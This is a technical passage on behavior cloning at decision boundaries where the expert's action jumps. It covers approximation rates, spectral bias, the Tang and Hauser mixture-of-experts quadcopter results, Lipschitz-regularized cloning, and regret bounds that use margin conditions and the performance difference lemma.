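Narrowing the ramp only requires larger weights. So why don't trained networks all have extremely narrow ramps?

One reason a cloned policy may not reproduce the jump is that it can fit the training data without one. If $n$ demonstrations are spread uniformly between −1 and 1, the nearest one on each side of zero is about $2/n$ away on average. Any function that goes from −1 to +1 inside that gap fits all the demonstrations exactly, so a jump and a ramp that fills the whole gap have the same training loss. With 100 demonstrations, the ramp would have a half-width of about 0.02.

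The width of the gap depends on the density of samples near the boundary rather than their total number. If demonstrations are ten times sparser around zero than elsewhere, the gap is ten times wider. Such sparse sampling is realistic because an expert tends to leave the boundary quickly. A driver who has begun to steer left of a post is soon in contexts where left is clearly better, so a long recording may contain only a few moments when the choice was still open.

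The gap also grows with the number of dimensions. If $d$ variables describe the context and each ranges from 0 to 1, $n$ samples are roughly $n^{-1/d}$ apart. A local learner predicts from the nearest demonstrations, so its predictions are uncertain in a strip of about that width on either side of the boundary. With 10,000 samples, the strip is about 0.01 wide in two dimensions and 0.32 wide in eight. Narrowing it to 0.01 in eight dimensions would take $10^{16}$ samples.

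Deep networks can do better than this if the boundary has a simple shape. Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2020), in *Advantage of Deep Neural Networks for Estimating Functions with Singularity on Hypersurfaces*, studied functions that are smooth within each of several regions and may jump between them. Let the boundaries have $\alpha$ derivatives and the function have $\beta$ derivatives inside each region. They proved that a suitably sized network trained with squared error on $n$ noisy samples has a mean squared error of at most about

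$$\max\left\{ n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},\;\; n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+d-1)} \right\}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can do substantially better on all functions of this kind. The first term is the cost of learning the function inside the regions, and the second is the cost of locating the boundary. An expert who only ever outputs −1 or +1 is constant inside each region, so only the second term matters.

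For $\alpha = 1$ the second term is $n^{-1/d}$, so the network does no better than the local rate. It does better when the boundary is smoother and the expert's actions inside the regions are not too irregular. This is because early layers can compute a smooth function that is zero on the boundary, such as the signed distance to it, and a later layer can apply a steep ramp to the result. The network then has to learn a smooth function instead of a discontinuous one, and demonstrations from distant parts of the boundary all help to locate it.

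The next table puts 10,000 samples into these formulas. The formulas leave out constants, so the numbers indicate how quickly the error shrinks, not its actual size. The last row comes from *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks* (Petersen and Voigtlaender, 2021), which assumes that the expert's labels contain no noise, as when the expert always acts the same way in the same context. The result is for "Barron-regular" boundaries, which, loosely speaking, vary mainly along a few directions.

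| Learner and boundary | Rate | Two dimensions | Eight dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local learner | $n^{-1/d}$ | 0.010 | 0.32 |
| Deep network, $\alpha = 1$ | $n^{-1/d}$ | 0.010 | 0.32 |
| Deep network, $\alpha = 2$ | $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| Deep network, $\alpha = 4$ | $n^{-4/(d+3)}$ | 0.0006 | 0.035 |
| Deep network, Barron-regular | $n^{-(d+2)/(3d+2)}$ | 0.010 | 0.029 |

The exponent in the last row approaches −1/3 as the number of dimensions grows, while the local exponent approaches zero. Smoothness helps some older methods less. Imaizumi and Fukumizu showed that kernel ridge regression, splines and other methods whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels cannot guarantee an error below about $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d-1)}$. With $\alpha = 2$ and eight dimensions, this bound is $n^{-2/11}$, compared with $n^{-2/9}$ for the network.

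A network's capacity, or number of weights, limits how closely it can follow a complicated boundary. In Petersen and Voigtlaender's 2017 construction, a network needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2(d-1)/\beta}$ nonzero weights to reach a root mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, where $\beta$ is the smoothness of the boundary and of the function between jumps. For $\beta = 2$, halving the error takes twice as many weights in two dimensions and 128 times as many in eight. The network needs far fewer weights if the decision depends on only a few features of the context. A camera image has many thousands of pixels, but which side of a post to pass may depend on little more than the post's position. If a smooth function can extract $k$ such features, $k$ replaces $d$ in the formula.

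### What training finds

These rates all assume that training finds the best network available. Imaizumi and Fukumizu state this assumption and show that if training ends with a loss $\Delta$ above the lowest possible, the bound on the error grows by $\Delta$. Training is likely to leave such a gap when the function has a jump.

In experiments reported in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), networks trained to reproduce a sum of sine waves fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes. Small random changes to the trained weights damaged the fit to the high-frequency waves most. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) cites evidence that networks also learn low frequencies first under quite different training algorithms, including quasi-Newton methods.

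A step contains waves of every frequency. Between −1 and 1,

$$\operatorname{sign}(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x + \frac{\sin 3\pi x}{3} + \frac{\sin 5\pi x}{5} + \dots\right)$$

Each term adds 4 to the slope at zero. It takes three terms to slightly exceed the slope of a ramp with $w = 0.1$, but 25 to reach the slope of one with $w = 0.01$, and the 25th term oscillates 49 times as fast as the first. The series shows why a learner that fits slow waves first begins with a gentle ramp and steepens it only gradually, although a network does not literally add these terms one by one.

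Sparse data make this worse. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) analysed a standard simplified model of very wide networks whose inputs lie on a sphere. They found that the time needed to fit a wave of frequency $\kappa$ near a point $x$ grows as $\kappa^d / p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the density of training data there. For inputs on a circle, where $d = 2$, doubling the frequency quadruples the time, and halving the density doubles it. An expert who moves quickly away from the switching boundary leaves few data near it, which gives the ramp a wide gap to fill and slows the training that would narrow the ramp.

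The engineer may not notice that training stopped too soon. Narrowing the ramp from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the mean squared error by only 0.003, and the ordinary errors of a real policy can easily hide a change that small.

### Three experts who look the same in the data

Suppose an engineer has ten recordings in which the post was within five centimetres of the centre. The driver went left in five and right in the other five. A regression policy fitted to these recordings is likely to steer nearly straight ahead. The driver's split between left and right could have at least three explanations, which call for different responses.

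If the driver always takes the wider side, the right action jumps at the centre, where the wider side changes. Each context has one right action, so the imitator's errors come from its limited resolution, and more demonstrations near the centre will narrow its ramp between the two actions.

The driver may instead not care which side to take when the post is this close to the centre, and may go left one day and right the next in exactly the same context, which makes the demonstrations multimodal. More data will not help a policy trained with squared error, because the conditional mean lies between the two actions and the policy will converge to it. It would be fine for the policy to pick either action and stick to it. *MARS Policy* (2026) attributes many of the difficulties of regression policies to multimodality, but notes that robots tend to face such a choice only at certain moments of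 a task, while one action is clearly right for the rest of it.

The driver may also have acted on hidden context, something the camera did not see, such as a closed lane behind the post on one side. The data then look multimodal, because the same camera image comes with two different actions, but the actions are not interchangeable. If each lane is closed half the time, an imitator that picks a side at random, or always picks the same one, will drive into a closed lane half the time. No choice of loss or network fixes this, because the input lacks the information needed to choose the open lane.

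A jump is easy to recognise when the context is a single number. The engineer can sort the ten recordings by the position of the post, and if the driver always took the wider side, all the swerves to one side come before all the swerves to the other. In eight dimensions, even the nearest recordings are far apart and there is no such ordering, so a driver who follows a precise rule may look like one who chooses at random. The best test is to put the expert back into exactly the same context several times, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a road. If the expert always takes the same action, the change seen in the recordings was a jump. If the action varies, the engineer can make the vehicle take each action in that context and compare the returns. Equal returns suggest multimodality, while returns that depend on something outside the camera's view suggest a hidden context.

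Florence and colleagues isolated the jump in a task with no images and no choice between equally good actions. A particle has to move to one goal and then to another, and the scripted expert switches goals abruptly once the particle is close to the first. With 2,000 demonstrations, policies trained with squared error succeeded 95% of the time in up to eight dimensions. They fell short of that rate in 16 dimensions, where an energy-based policy still reached it. So a regression policy can succeed despite a jump, even in several dimensions, if a few intermediate actions near the boundary don't cause the task to fail.

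This is also a reason not to assume that multimodality explains every failure of a regression policy. Pan and colleagues compared generative policies on common cloning benchmarks and concluded that the policies' success did not come from capturing several actions for the same context.

### A quadcopter and an obstacle

*Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (Tang and Hauser, 2018) gives an early and unusually clear demonstration of averaging at a jump. The expert was a numerical optimiser, which had no hidden information and kept the best path it could find for each problem. The imitator took a few numbers describing the problem and output the entire path at once. A feedback controller then tried to follow that path in simulation.

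They compared a single network with a mixture of experts, in which each "expert" is a small network rather than a demonstrator. They sorted the optimal paths into clusters so that, ideally, the path would vary continuously with the problem within each cluster. They then trained a small regression network on each cluster and a classifier to choose which network to use. Because the classifier selects only one network, the output can jump when its choice changes.

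In the hardest task, a quadcopter had to fly to a fixed point past a spherical obstacle. Seven numbers described each problem: the three coordinates of the starting position, the three coordinates of the sphere's centre, and the sphere's radius, which lay between 1 and 5. Tang and Hauser kept only problems in which the obstacle blocked the path that would otherwise have been optimal, and collected 616,758 optimal paths. They grouped these into eight clusters by the direction in which the obstacle deflected the path.

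Tang and Hauser tested both models on 10,000 new problems and measured how deep into the sphere the quadcopter went. The single network's paths went in by 0.315 on average, and the mixture's by 0.043. The mixture was also smaller, with about 0.9 million weights against the single network's 1.3 million. In one example, the optimal path switched from above the sphere to below it as the starting point moved vertically. Near the switch, the single network predicted a path that went through the sphere. Many of the mixture's paths still grazed the surface, and they recommend adding a safety margin or a separate collision-avoidance system.

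In a control version without the obstacle, both models brought the quadcopter to its target in all 1,000 tests, and their prediction errors were almost identical. The single network could therefore learn to fly a quadcopter, but it failed to learn which way to go round the obstacle.

The choice of clusters made a large difference. When Tang and Hauser used k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar paths automatically, the average depth was 0.167, even though the classifier predicted those clusters more accurately (96.4% against 88.9%). K-means probably put paths from different sides of the obstacle into the same cluster, so some of the small networks still had to average them. Their prediction error was more than twice as large. Choosing the wrong cluster does less harm than averaging, because the quadcopter then follows a path that is reasonable for a slightly different problem.

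The simplest task shows the same thing in more detail. A weak motor has to swing a pendulum upright, and the pendulum may finish at any of three angles, each a full turn from the next. Where the best final angle switches from one to another, the single network predicted a final angle between two upright positions.

| Model | Prediction error | Successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.046 | 717 |
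| Mixture, trained jointly from random weights | 0.035 | 829 |
| Mixture, clusters by final angle | 0.030 | 998 |
| The same mixture, then retrained jointly | 0.026–0.028 | 896–969 |
| Mixture, ten k-means clusters | 0.051 | 1,000 |

Retraining all parts of the mixture together lowered both the prediction error and the success rate. The classifier makes some mistakes near the boundary, so joint training gives the small networks some examples from the wrong side, and they reduce their error by moving their predictions towards the average. The mixture with ten clusters had the largest error but never failed.

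These results are from 2018 and used networks with one or two hidden layers. The best clusters for the quadcopter came from a designer who already knew that the sides of the obstacle mattered. The results show that averaging can cause serious failures even with hundreds of thousands of perfect demonstrations, but not how often it does so in tasks that weren't set up with an obstacle in the way.

### Smoothing on purpose

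Some engineers deliberately make the imitator less steep, because a policy whose action changes greatly with a small change in input may behave badly when sensor noise makes the input slightly wrong. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) train policies under a chosen limit $L$ on the Lipschitz constant. A network's constant is at most the product of a certain norm of each layer's weights, so they add a penalty to the loss whenever that product exceeds $L$.

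In return they obtain a guarantee. If the sensor error is never larger than a small $\epsilon$, and if the rewards and the dynamics themselves vary smoothly, the noise lowers the policy's expected return by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(L_r + \frac{\gamma R_{\max} L_P}{1-\gamma}\right) L\,\epsilon$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $L_r$ and $L_P$ bound how fast the reward and the transition probabilities change. In a simulated humanoid that learns to walk, the worst kind of noise they tried left an ordinary clone with an average return of 2,348, and a clone with $L = 5$ with 3,548. Without noise the returns were 5,399 and 5,313, a difference well within the variation between runs. The smoothed clones also did better under the worst noise in the three other tasks they tried, with only a slight loss in its absence.

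At a jump, the same limit forces the policy to ramp between actions. In the worked example, $L = 5$ requires a ramp with a half-width of at least 0.2, so a fifth of all contexts would receive an intermediate action, and the mean squared action error would be at least 0.067. Doubling $L$ halves the ramp's minimum width but doubles the loss of return that the guarantee allows. Wu and colleagues warn of "interpolation errors" if the limit is too strict, and found that performance without noise suffers when $L$ is too small.

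The protection also matters less at the jump than the formula suggests. If an expert's action jumps at zero and its sensor is wrong by up to 0.03, the noise can change the expert's choice only when $x$ is within 0.03 of zero, where the two actions differ in reward by at most 0.06. The guarantee does not apply to this expert, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet the noise hardly affects its reward. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a large constant need not be fragile. Even with a perfect sensor, the smoothed policy outputs 0.1 at $x = 0.02$ and gets a reward of 0.012, compared with the expert's 1.02.

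Their experiments could hardly have revealed this drawback. The experts for the three walking and hopping tasks were neural networks that output a single continuous action, so their actions may have changed steeply in places but could not jump. In the fourth task, balancing a pole on a cart, the only actions are to push left or right. A smoothed imitator can become unsure which to choose, but it cannot output an intermediate push.

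## Why can a policy match more actions and earn less?

Three imitators copy the expert from the worked example, each with a different flaw. The reward is still $a^2 + xa$, and the contexts are still uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

- A is the ramp $x/w$ with half-width $w = 0.1$.
- B jumps from −1 to +1 as the expert does, but at $x = 0.1$ instead of zero.
- C jumps at zero, but goes back to −1 for $x$ above 0.9, where the expert still outputs +1.

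A's mean squared error is $w/3$, or 0.033, as before. B and C are each wrong on an interval of length 0.1 out of a total length of 2, which is 5% of contexts. Every wrong action differs from the expert's by 2, so both have a mean squared error of $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$.

On the right half of the ramp, the expert earns $1 + x$ and A earns $x^2/w^2 + x^2/w$. The left half is a mirror image, so A's average regret is

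$$\int_0^w \left(1 + x - \frac{x^2}{w^2} - \frac{x^2}{w}\right) dx = w + \frac{w^2}{2} - \frac{w}{3} - \frac{w^2}{3} = \frac{2w}{3} + \frac{w^2}{6}$$

which is 0.068 for $w = 0.1$. When B or C picks −1 and the expert picks +1, the loss is $(1+x) - (1-x) = 2x$. Their average regrets are therefore

$$\text{B: } \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{0.1} 2x\,dx = \frac{0.01}{2} = 0.005 \qquad\qquad \text{C: } \frac{1}{2}\int_{0.9}^{1} 2x\,dx = \frac{1 - 0.81}{2} = 0.095$$

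| Imitator | Actions that differ from the expert's | Mean squared error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ramp) | 10% | 0.033 | 0.068 |
| B (switches late) | 5% | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| C (wrong at the far end) | 5% | 0.2 | 0.095 |

The expert earns 1.5 on average, so B loses 0.3% of the available reward, A loses 4.6% and C loses 6.3%.

An engineer who selects the policy with the lowest squared error will choose A, which has one sixth of B's error but about fourteen times B's regret. A would match B's regret only if its ramp were about thirteen times narrower, and its squared error would then be one eightieth of B's.

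B and C match the same number of actions, but C has nineteen times the regret, so accuracy doesn't help to choose between them. Accuracy can even rank the worse policy higher. If B switched at $x = 0.4$, it would get 20% of actions wrong, four times as many as C, but its regret of 0.08 would still be lower than C's.

### What each error costs

Let $e$ be the distance between the imitator's action and the expert's. Substituting it into the reward gives the regret in a single context:

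$$\text{regret} = e\,(2 - e + |x|)$$

| Distance from the expert's action | Squared error | Regret at $x = 0.05$ | Regret at $x = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 1.90 |

Squared error grows with distance from the expert's action. Near the boundary, regret peaks when the imitator's action is about halfway across the action range, then falls almost to zero at the other end, where the action is nearly as good as the expert's. At $x = 0.95$, however, actions in the middle and at the other end are both bad.

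The last row is the action gap, the difference in action value between the best action and the best alternative. Taken literally, this gap is always zero when actions are continuous, because an alternative such as 0.999 earns almost the same reward as the best action, 1. The more useful gap here is the difference in height between the two peaks of the reward, which is $2|x|$. B makes its mistakes where this gap is below 0.2, and C where it is above 1.8.

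The action gap does not explain A's regret, which comes from the valley between the peaks. To see how much the depth of the valley matters, let the reward be $ka^2 + xa$ for some positive number $k$. At the boundary, the middle action now earns $k$ less than either end. The best actions are the same for every $k$, and so is the gap between the two ends, so the regrets of B and C do not change. A's regret becomes

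$$\frac{2kw}{3} + \frac{w^2}{6}$$

With $k = 1$, this is the 0.068 from before. At $k = 0.05$, A and B have the same regret. As $k$ approaches zero, the valley disappears and A's regret falls to 0.0017, a third of B's. In that limit the reward is linear, as in Salas's $xy$ problem, and the policy with the lowest squared error is also the best one.

The expert's actions are identical for every positive $k$, so the demonstrations contain no information about the depth of the valley. An engineer who has only these demonstrations cannot tell whether A or B is the better policy without some knowledge of the reward or a trial run. Training losses that weight each error by its regret have the same limitation, because the regret must come from a source other than the demonstrations.

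### How the action gap limits regret

If an imitator like B switches at $x = \delta$ instead of zero, its regret is $\delta^2/2$. Locating the boundary ten times more accurately reduces the regret a hundredfold, because the imitator is wrong in a tenth as many contexts and loses a tenth as much in each, on average. Statisticians who study classification generalise this argument using the margin condition.

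Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, considered a label that is either 0 or 1, and equals 1 with probability $\eta(x)$ in context $x$. The best classifier predicts 1 wherever $\eta(x)$ is at least one half. Any other classifier makes more errors, and its extra error rate is the average of $|2\eta(x) - 1|$ over the contexts where it disagrees with the best one, counting the remaining contexts as zero. A disagreement where $\eta$ is close to one half adds very little. The margin condition limits how common such contexts are:

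$$P\big(|\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}| \le t\big) \le C\,t^{\alpha}$$

A large $\alpha$ means close calls are rare. Tsybakov used the condition to prove that if a classifier disagrees with the best one in a small enough share $m$ of contexts, its error rate exceeds the best one's by at least a constant times $m^{(1+\alpha)/\alpha}$.

The same proof works for regret with the action gap in place of $|2\eta(x) - 1|$. In the worked example, the gap is at most $t$ in a share $t/2$ of contexts. Suppose a policy always outputs −1 or +1 and picks the wrong one in a share $m$ of contexts. Then in at least a share $m - t/2$ of contexts, the policy is wrong and the gap is larger than $t$, so it loses more than $t$ in reward. Its regret is therefore at least $t(m - t/2)$ for any $t$. Setting $t = m$ maximises this lower bound, giving $m^2/2$.

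For this reward, regret is lowest, at $m^2$, when the errors surround the boundary, and highest, at $2m - m^2$, when they are as far from it as possible. A policy that gets 5% of actions wrong ($m = 0.05$) can therefore have a regret anywhere between 0.0025 and 0.0975. B and C are close to the two ends of this range.

In Tsybakov's setting, errors near the boundary add little to the expected error rate because the labels there are noisy. The expert in the worked example is never inconsistent, so $\eta$ is always 0 or 1 and every mismatch lowers accuracy equally. If the expert instead chose +1 with probability $(1+x)/2$, its choices would be almost random near the boundary and almost perfectly consistent at the ends. No imitator could then match more than 75% of its actions on average. B would match 74.75% and C 70.25%, and each would fall short of the maximum by exactly half its regret. When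 an expert's inconsistency depends on the action gap in this way, accuracy against its actions also measures regret, at least for policies that always pick one of the two actions. But real experts may be inconsistent for other reasons, such as tiredness, and a flawless expert's data don't show which decisions mattered.

The margin condition also gives an upper bound on regret, which Farahmand proved in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011) for policies that choose the action with the highest estimated value. Farahmand wanted to explain why such policies are often nearly optimal even when their estimates are still poor. In a simulated random walk along a chain of 500 states, with $\gamma = 0.95$, after an algorithm had updated its estimates $k$ times, their largest error had shrunk in proportion to $\gamma^k$, but the regret of the resulting policy had shrunk roughly as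 $\gamma^{1.85k}$.

Farahmand's theorem is for problems with two actions, and it assumes that the action gap $g(x)$ satisfies

$$P\big(0 < g(x) \le t\big) \le c\,t^{\alpha}$$

If no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the regret is at most

$$2^{1+\alpha}\,c\,K\,\varepsilon^{1+\alpha}$$

where $K$ allows for the policy visiting some contexts more often than the optimal policy does. In a one-step problem with the same distribution of contexts throughout, $K = 1$.

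If both estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, their difference is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true difference. The policy can therefore pick the wrong action only where the true difference is at most $2\varepsilon$. It loses at most $2\varepsilon$ in each of these contexts, and they make up a share of at most $c(2\varepsilon)^\alpha$, so its average loss is at most $c(2\varepsilon)^{1+\alpha}$.

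In the worked example, $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 1/2$, so the bound is $2\varepsilon^2$. A learner that underestimates the value of +1 by 0.1 and overestimates the value of −1 by 0.1 will switch at $x = 0.1$, as B does. The bound is then 0.02, and B's actual regret is 0.005. To make C's mistake, a learner would have to misjudge at least one of the two values by 0.9 or more. To prefer the middle action to both ends at $x = 0$, as A does, it would have to misjudge at least one value by 0.5 or more.

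Cloning has no such protection, because it never compares action values. Squared error and log-loss penalise a wrong action at 0.95 no more than the same wrong action at 0.05. C's mistake could arise if the demonstrations included no contexts above 0.9 and the network extrapolated badly.

Farahmand's bound is weaker when an engineer knows only the average error of the value estimates, not the largest, which is the usual case. With $\alpha = 1$ and the root mean squared error in place of $\varepsilon$, the exponent falls from 2 to 4/3, because the average can be small even when errors are large in a few contexts where the choice matters. However, the argument also works under a weaker condition than a limit on the largest error. In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), whose technique Farahmand borrowed, required only that large estimation errors be very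 unlikely in any given context. They divided contexts into those within some distance $\delta$ of a tie and the rest. Contexts near a tie add at most a constant times $\delta^{1+\alpha}$ to the loss, and a mistake anywhere else requires an estimation error above $\delta$, which is rare.

Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to tasks with many steps and any finite number of actions. They simulated a task with two continuous state variables and two actions, and estimated the action values from between 64 and 512 recorded transitions. The regret fell approximately as $n^{-0.96}$ as the number of transitions $n$ grew, faster than the $n^{-1/2}$ suggested by earlier theory. With $\alpha = 1$, their theorem gives $n^{-1}$, so reducing the regret tenfold takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much.

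Hu and colleagues argue that $\alpha = 1$ is typical when contexts are continuous. The action values of two options usually cross at an angle, as $1+x$ and $1-x$ do, so the gap grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. They prove the $\alpha = 1$ result for action values that are linear in a set of features with a bounded probability density, and offer only a heuristic argument for other cases. The exponent also depends on where the contexts fall, and is larger when contexts near the boundary are rare.

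A gap that opens abruptly helps a learner that compares values, because there are fewer close calls to get wrong, but it hurts an imitator that puts the boundary in slightly the wrong place. If the gap grows as $|x|^k$, switching $\delta$ too late loses reward proportional to $\delta^{k+1}$. With $k = 1$, the loss is proportional to $\delta^2$, as before. With $k = 0$, the gap is large right up to the boundary, as in the treadmill example without discounting, and the loss shrinks only linearly with $\delta$.

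### Does a small action error guarantee a small regret?

The margin results do not cover a policy that outputs an action between the expert's two. Continuous actions require a bound that depends on how far the imitator's action is from the expert's. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) derives such a bound.

A bound by Xu, Li and Yu uses the *total variation* distance between the expert's policy and the imitator's. For deterministic policies, this distance is 1 in every context where their actions differ, however slightly, and 0 elsewhere. An imitator that always steers a millionth of a degree too far left is therefore at the maximum distance from its expert, and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

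Maran and colleagues used the *Wasserstein distance* instead. If one pictures a probability distribution as a pile of sand, this is the smallest average distance one has to move the sand to turn one pile into the other. For two deterministic policies, it is simply the distance between their actions. Their first theorem concerns the action value under the imitator, $Q^I(c,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the imitator. If $Q^I$ has a finite Lipschitz constant $L_Q$, then

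$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{imitator}) \le \frac{L_Q}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[W(c)\big]$$

where $W(c)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two policies in context $c$, and the average is over the contexts that the expert visits.

The proof uses the performance difference lemma, a standard identity that expresses the difference in return as a sum of one-step differences over the contexts the expert visits. Each difference is between the return from taking the expert's action once and then following the imitator, and the return from following the imitator immediately. The two actions are a distance $W$ apart, so their values under $Q^I$ differ by at most $L_Q W$. With deterministic policies, the average distance is at most the root mean squared error, so training that drives the squared error to zero also drives this bound to zero.

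The worked example has only one step, so $\gamma = 0$ and $Q^I$ is the reward. Its slope in the action is $2a + x$, which is never steeper than 3. The regret is therefore at most three times the average distance between the actions, which gives upper bounds of 0.15 for A and 0.3 for both B and C. All three actual regrets are below their bounds, but B has the lowest regret even though A has the lowest bound.

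A small action error therefore limits regret, but a reversal is still possible because the constant is set by the worst case, a steep descent into the valley. A's errors on the ramp are close to this worst case, and its regret is almost half its bound. B's regret is less than a fiftieth of its bound because its errors take it across the valley to the other peak. A deeper valley between the same two actions has steeper sides, which makes the constant larger, so the action error must be smaller for the bound to be useful.

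The choice of distance also matters. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* defines the smoothness of a policy with a distance that lies between the other two. This distance treats two actions as the same if they differ by less than a threshold, and counts all larger differences equally. The next table compares the imitators with the expert under each distance, with the threshold set to 0.5.

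| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between actions (Wasserstein) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of actions that differ at all (total variation) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Share that differ by more than 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Regret | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.095 |

A is the best copy by average distance, the worst by total variation, and tied with the others by thresholded distance. B and C are both wrong by exactly 2 in exactly 5% of contexts, so they score the same on all three measures and on any other measure that depends only on the distance between actions.

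### When the bound loses its force

In a one-step problem the Lipschitz constant comes from the reward alone. In a longer task, $Q^I$ can be much steeper than the reward, and Harder and Peitz's condition $\gamma L < 1$ on the growth of small differences applies again. Let $L_p$ limit how fast the next context changes with the current context and action, and let $L_\pi$ be the imitator's own Lipschitz constant. The growth factor per step is then $L_p(1+L_\pi)$, and the condition that guarantees a finite $L_Q$ becomes

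$$\gamma L_p (1 + L_\pi) < 1$$

Maran and colleagues call this condition very demanding and often unrealistic, and a steep ramp makes it harder to meet. For A, $L_\pi = 10$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the condition holds only if $L_p$ is below about 0.1, which means the physical system would have to reduce small differences about tenfold at every step.

They showed with a simple example that no bound of this form holds in general. The context is a position between 0 and 1, starting at 0. Each step adds the action to the position and multiplies the result by $L_p$, up to a maximum of 1, and the reward falls with distance from 0. The expert always outputs 0 and stays at 0. The imitator always outputs a tiny positive number, and its position moves away from 0 exponentially. If $\gamma L_p$ is at least 1, the ratio of lost return to action error grows without limit as the action error shrinks. Both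 policies are constant, so this failure is not caused by a jump in the optimal action.

A weaker guarantee does survive. If the rewards and the dynamics have finite Lipschitz constants, if the imitator does too, and if the ranges of contexts and actions are bounded, then $Q^I$ is Hölder continuous. The loss of return is at most a constant times $D^\beta$, where $D$ is the root mean squared action error and $\beta$ can be any positive exponent up to 1 that is smaller than

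$$\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\ln\big(L_p(1+L_\pi)\big)}$$

This is Harder and Peitz's exponent with the new growth factor. Maran and colleagues used the drifting example to prove that a larger exponent is impossible in general.

At a jump, this guarantee hardly improves as the imitator gets better. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_p = 1$, with the contexts distributed as before. Narrowing the ramp from $w = 0.1$ to $w = 0.01$ lowers $D$ from 0.18 to 0.058, but it also raises $L_\pi$ from 10 to 100, which lowers the limit on $\beta$ from 0.044 to 0.023. With $\beta$ at its limit, $D^\beta$ goes from 0.93 to 0.94. It never approaches zero, however narrow the ramp, whereas in the one-step problem, narrowing the ramp tenfold reduces the regret about tenfold.

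The guarantee relies on smoothness, so it does not apply to B, even though B loses the least of the imitators in the one-step problem. B's reward jumps where B switches, so in a longer task $Q^I$ could jump too. The guarantee does apply to the ramp, but it is very weak there.

Maran and colleagues do not need to assume smoothness if random noise disturbs every action before it takes effect. The noise averages $Q^I$ over nearby actions, and this average has a limited slope even if $Q^I$ has jumps. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the constant $L_Q$ in the first theorem becomes $Q_{\max}/\sigma$, where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the action value, so doubling $\sigma$ halves the bound.

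This guarantee compares a noisy imitator with a noisy expert, so it is useful only if the expert still performs well with the noise added. Maran and colleagues added noise to nine trained experts, one for each combination of three learning algorithms and three simulated tasks, and report no significant drop in performance for at least seven of them. But a better bound does not necessarily mean lower regret. In the worked example, if noisy actions may fall slightly outside the range from −1 to 1, the noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the expected reward of every action. The expert and the ramp gain the same amount, so A's regret is still 0.068.

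## What does the jump cost over many steps?

In a task with many steps, the *performance difference lemma* expresses the total loss of return as a sum of one-step regrets. Suppose that the task has $H$ steps and no discounting, and that the expert is optimal. Let $V_h$ and $Q_h$ be the optimal value and the action value at step $h$. Then

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{imitator}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[\,V_h(c_h) - Q_h(c_h,a_h)\,\big]$$

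where $c_h$ and $a_h$ are the contexts and actions that occur while the imitator is in control. The proof takes one line. $Q_h(c_h,a_h)$ is the expected reward at step $h$ plus the expected value of $V_{h+1}(c_{h+1})$, so each term equals $V_h - V_{h+1} - r_h$ on average. In the sum, every $V$ cancels except the first, which is the expert's return, and what remains is the imitator's total reward with a minus sign.

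The version that Maran and colleagues used sums over the expert's contexts, while this one sums over the contexts the imitator reaches, some of which may not appear in any demonstration.

An error that is rare at each step becomes likely over a long run. Suppose each step of the worked example draws a fresh context and the imitator is a ramp with $w = 0.01$, so that 1% of contexts fall on the ramp. A run of 100 steps misses the ramp with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so 63% of runs enter it at least once. The share is 10% for runs of 10 steps and 99% for runs of 500.

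The reward lost over a run depends on how an intermediate action affects later steps. In the worked example, it lowers the reward of a single step, so the ramp's average regret of 0.0067 per step adds up to 0.67 over a 100-step run in which the expert earns 150. If an intermediate action ends the run, as hitting a post would, the imitator completes 63 of the 100 steps on average and loses about 37% of the return. The lemma covers this case too, because the regret of the action that ends the run includes all the reward that would have followed.

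Contexts in a real run are not independent. A vehicle that lingers near a boundary may be in the strip for several steps in one run and none in the next. The average is still one step in the strip per run, but fewer runs are affected.

### Far-apart paths with equal returns

An imitator can follow a different path from the expert and lose almost nothing. Suppose the post is half a centimetre to the right of the vehicle's line. The expert passes on the left, and an imitator that switches one centimetre too late passes on the right. By the formula for the single post, the imitator's regret is 0.01.

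Many theoretical results about cloning bound the distance between the expert's path and the imitator's. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) start the expert and the imitator from the same place. At each step, they add the squared distance between the two positions to the squared distance between the two actions and cap the total at 1. They then sum these totals over the run. The action of the imitator that passes on the right differs from the expert's by 2 at every step, so if the approach to the post takes nine steps, this imitator scores the maximum of 9, the same as one that drives straight into the post.

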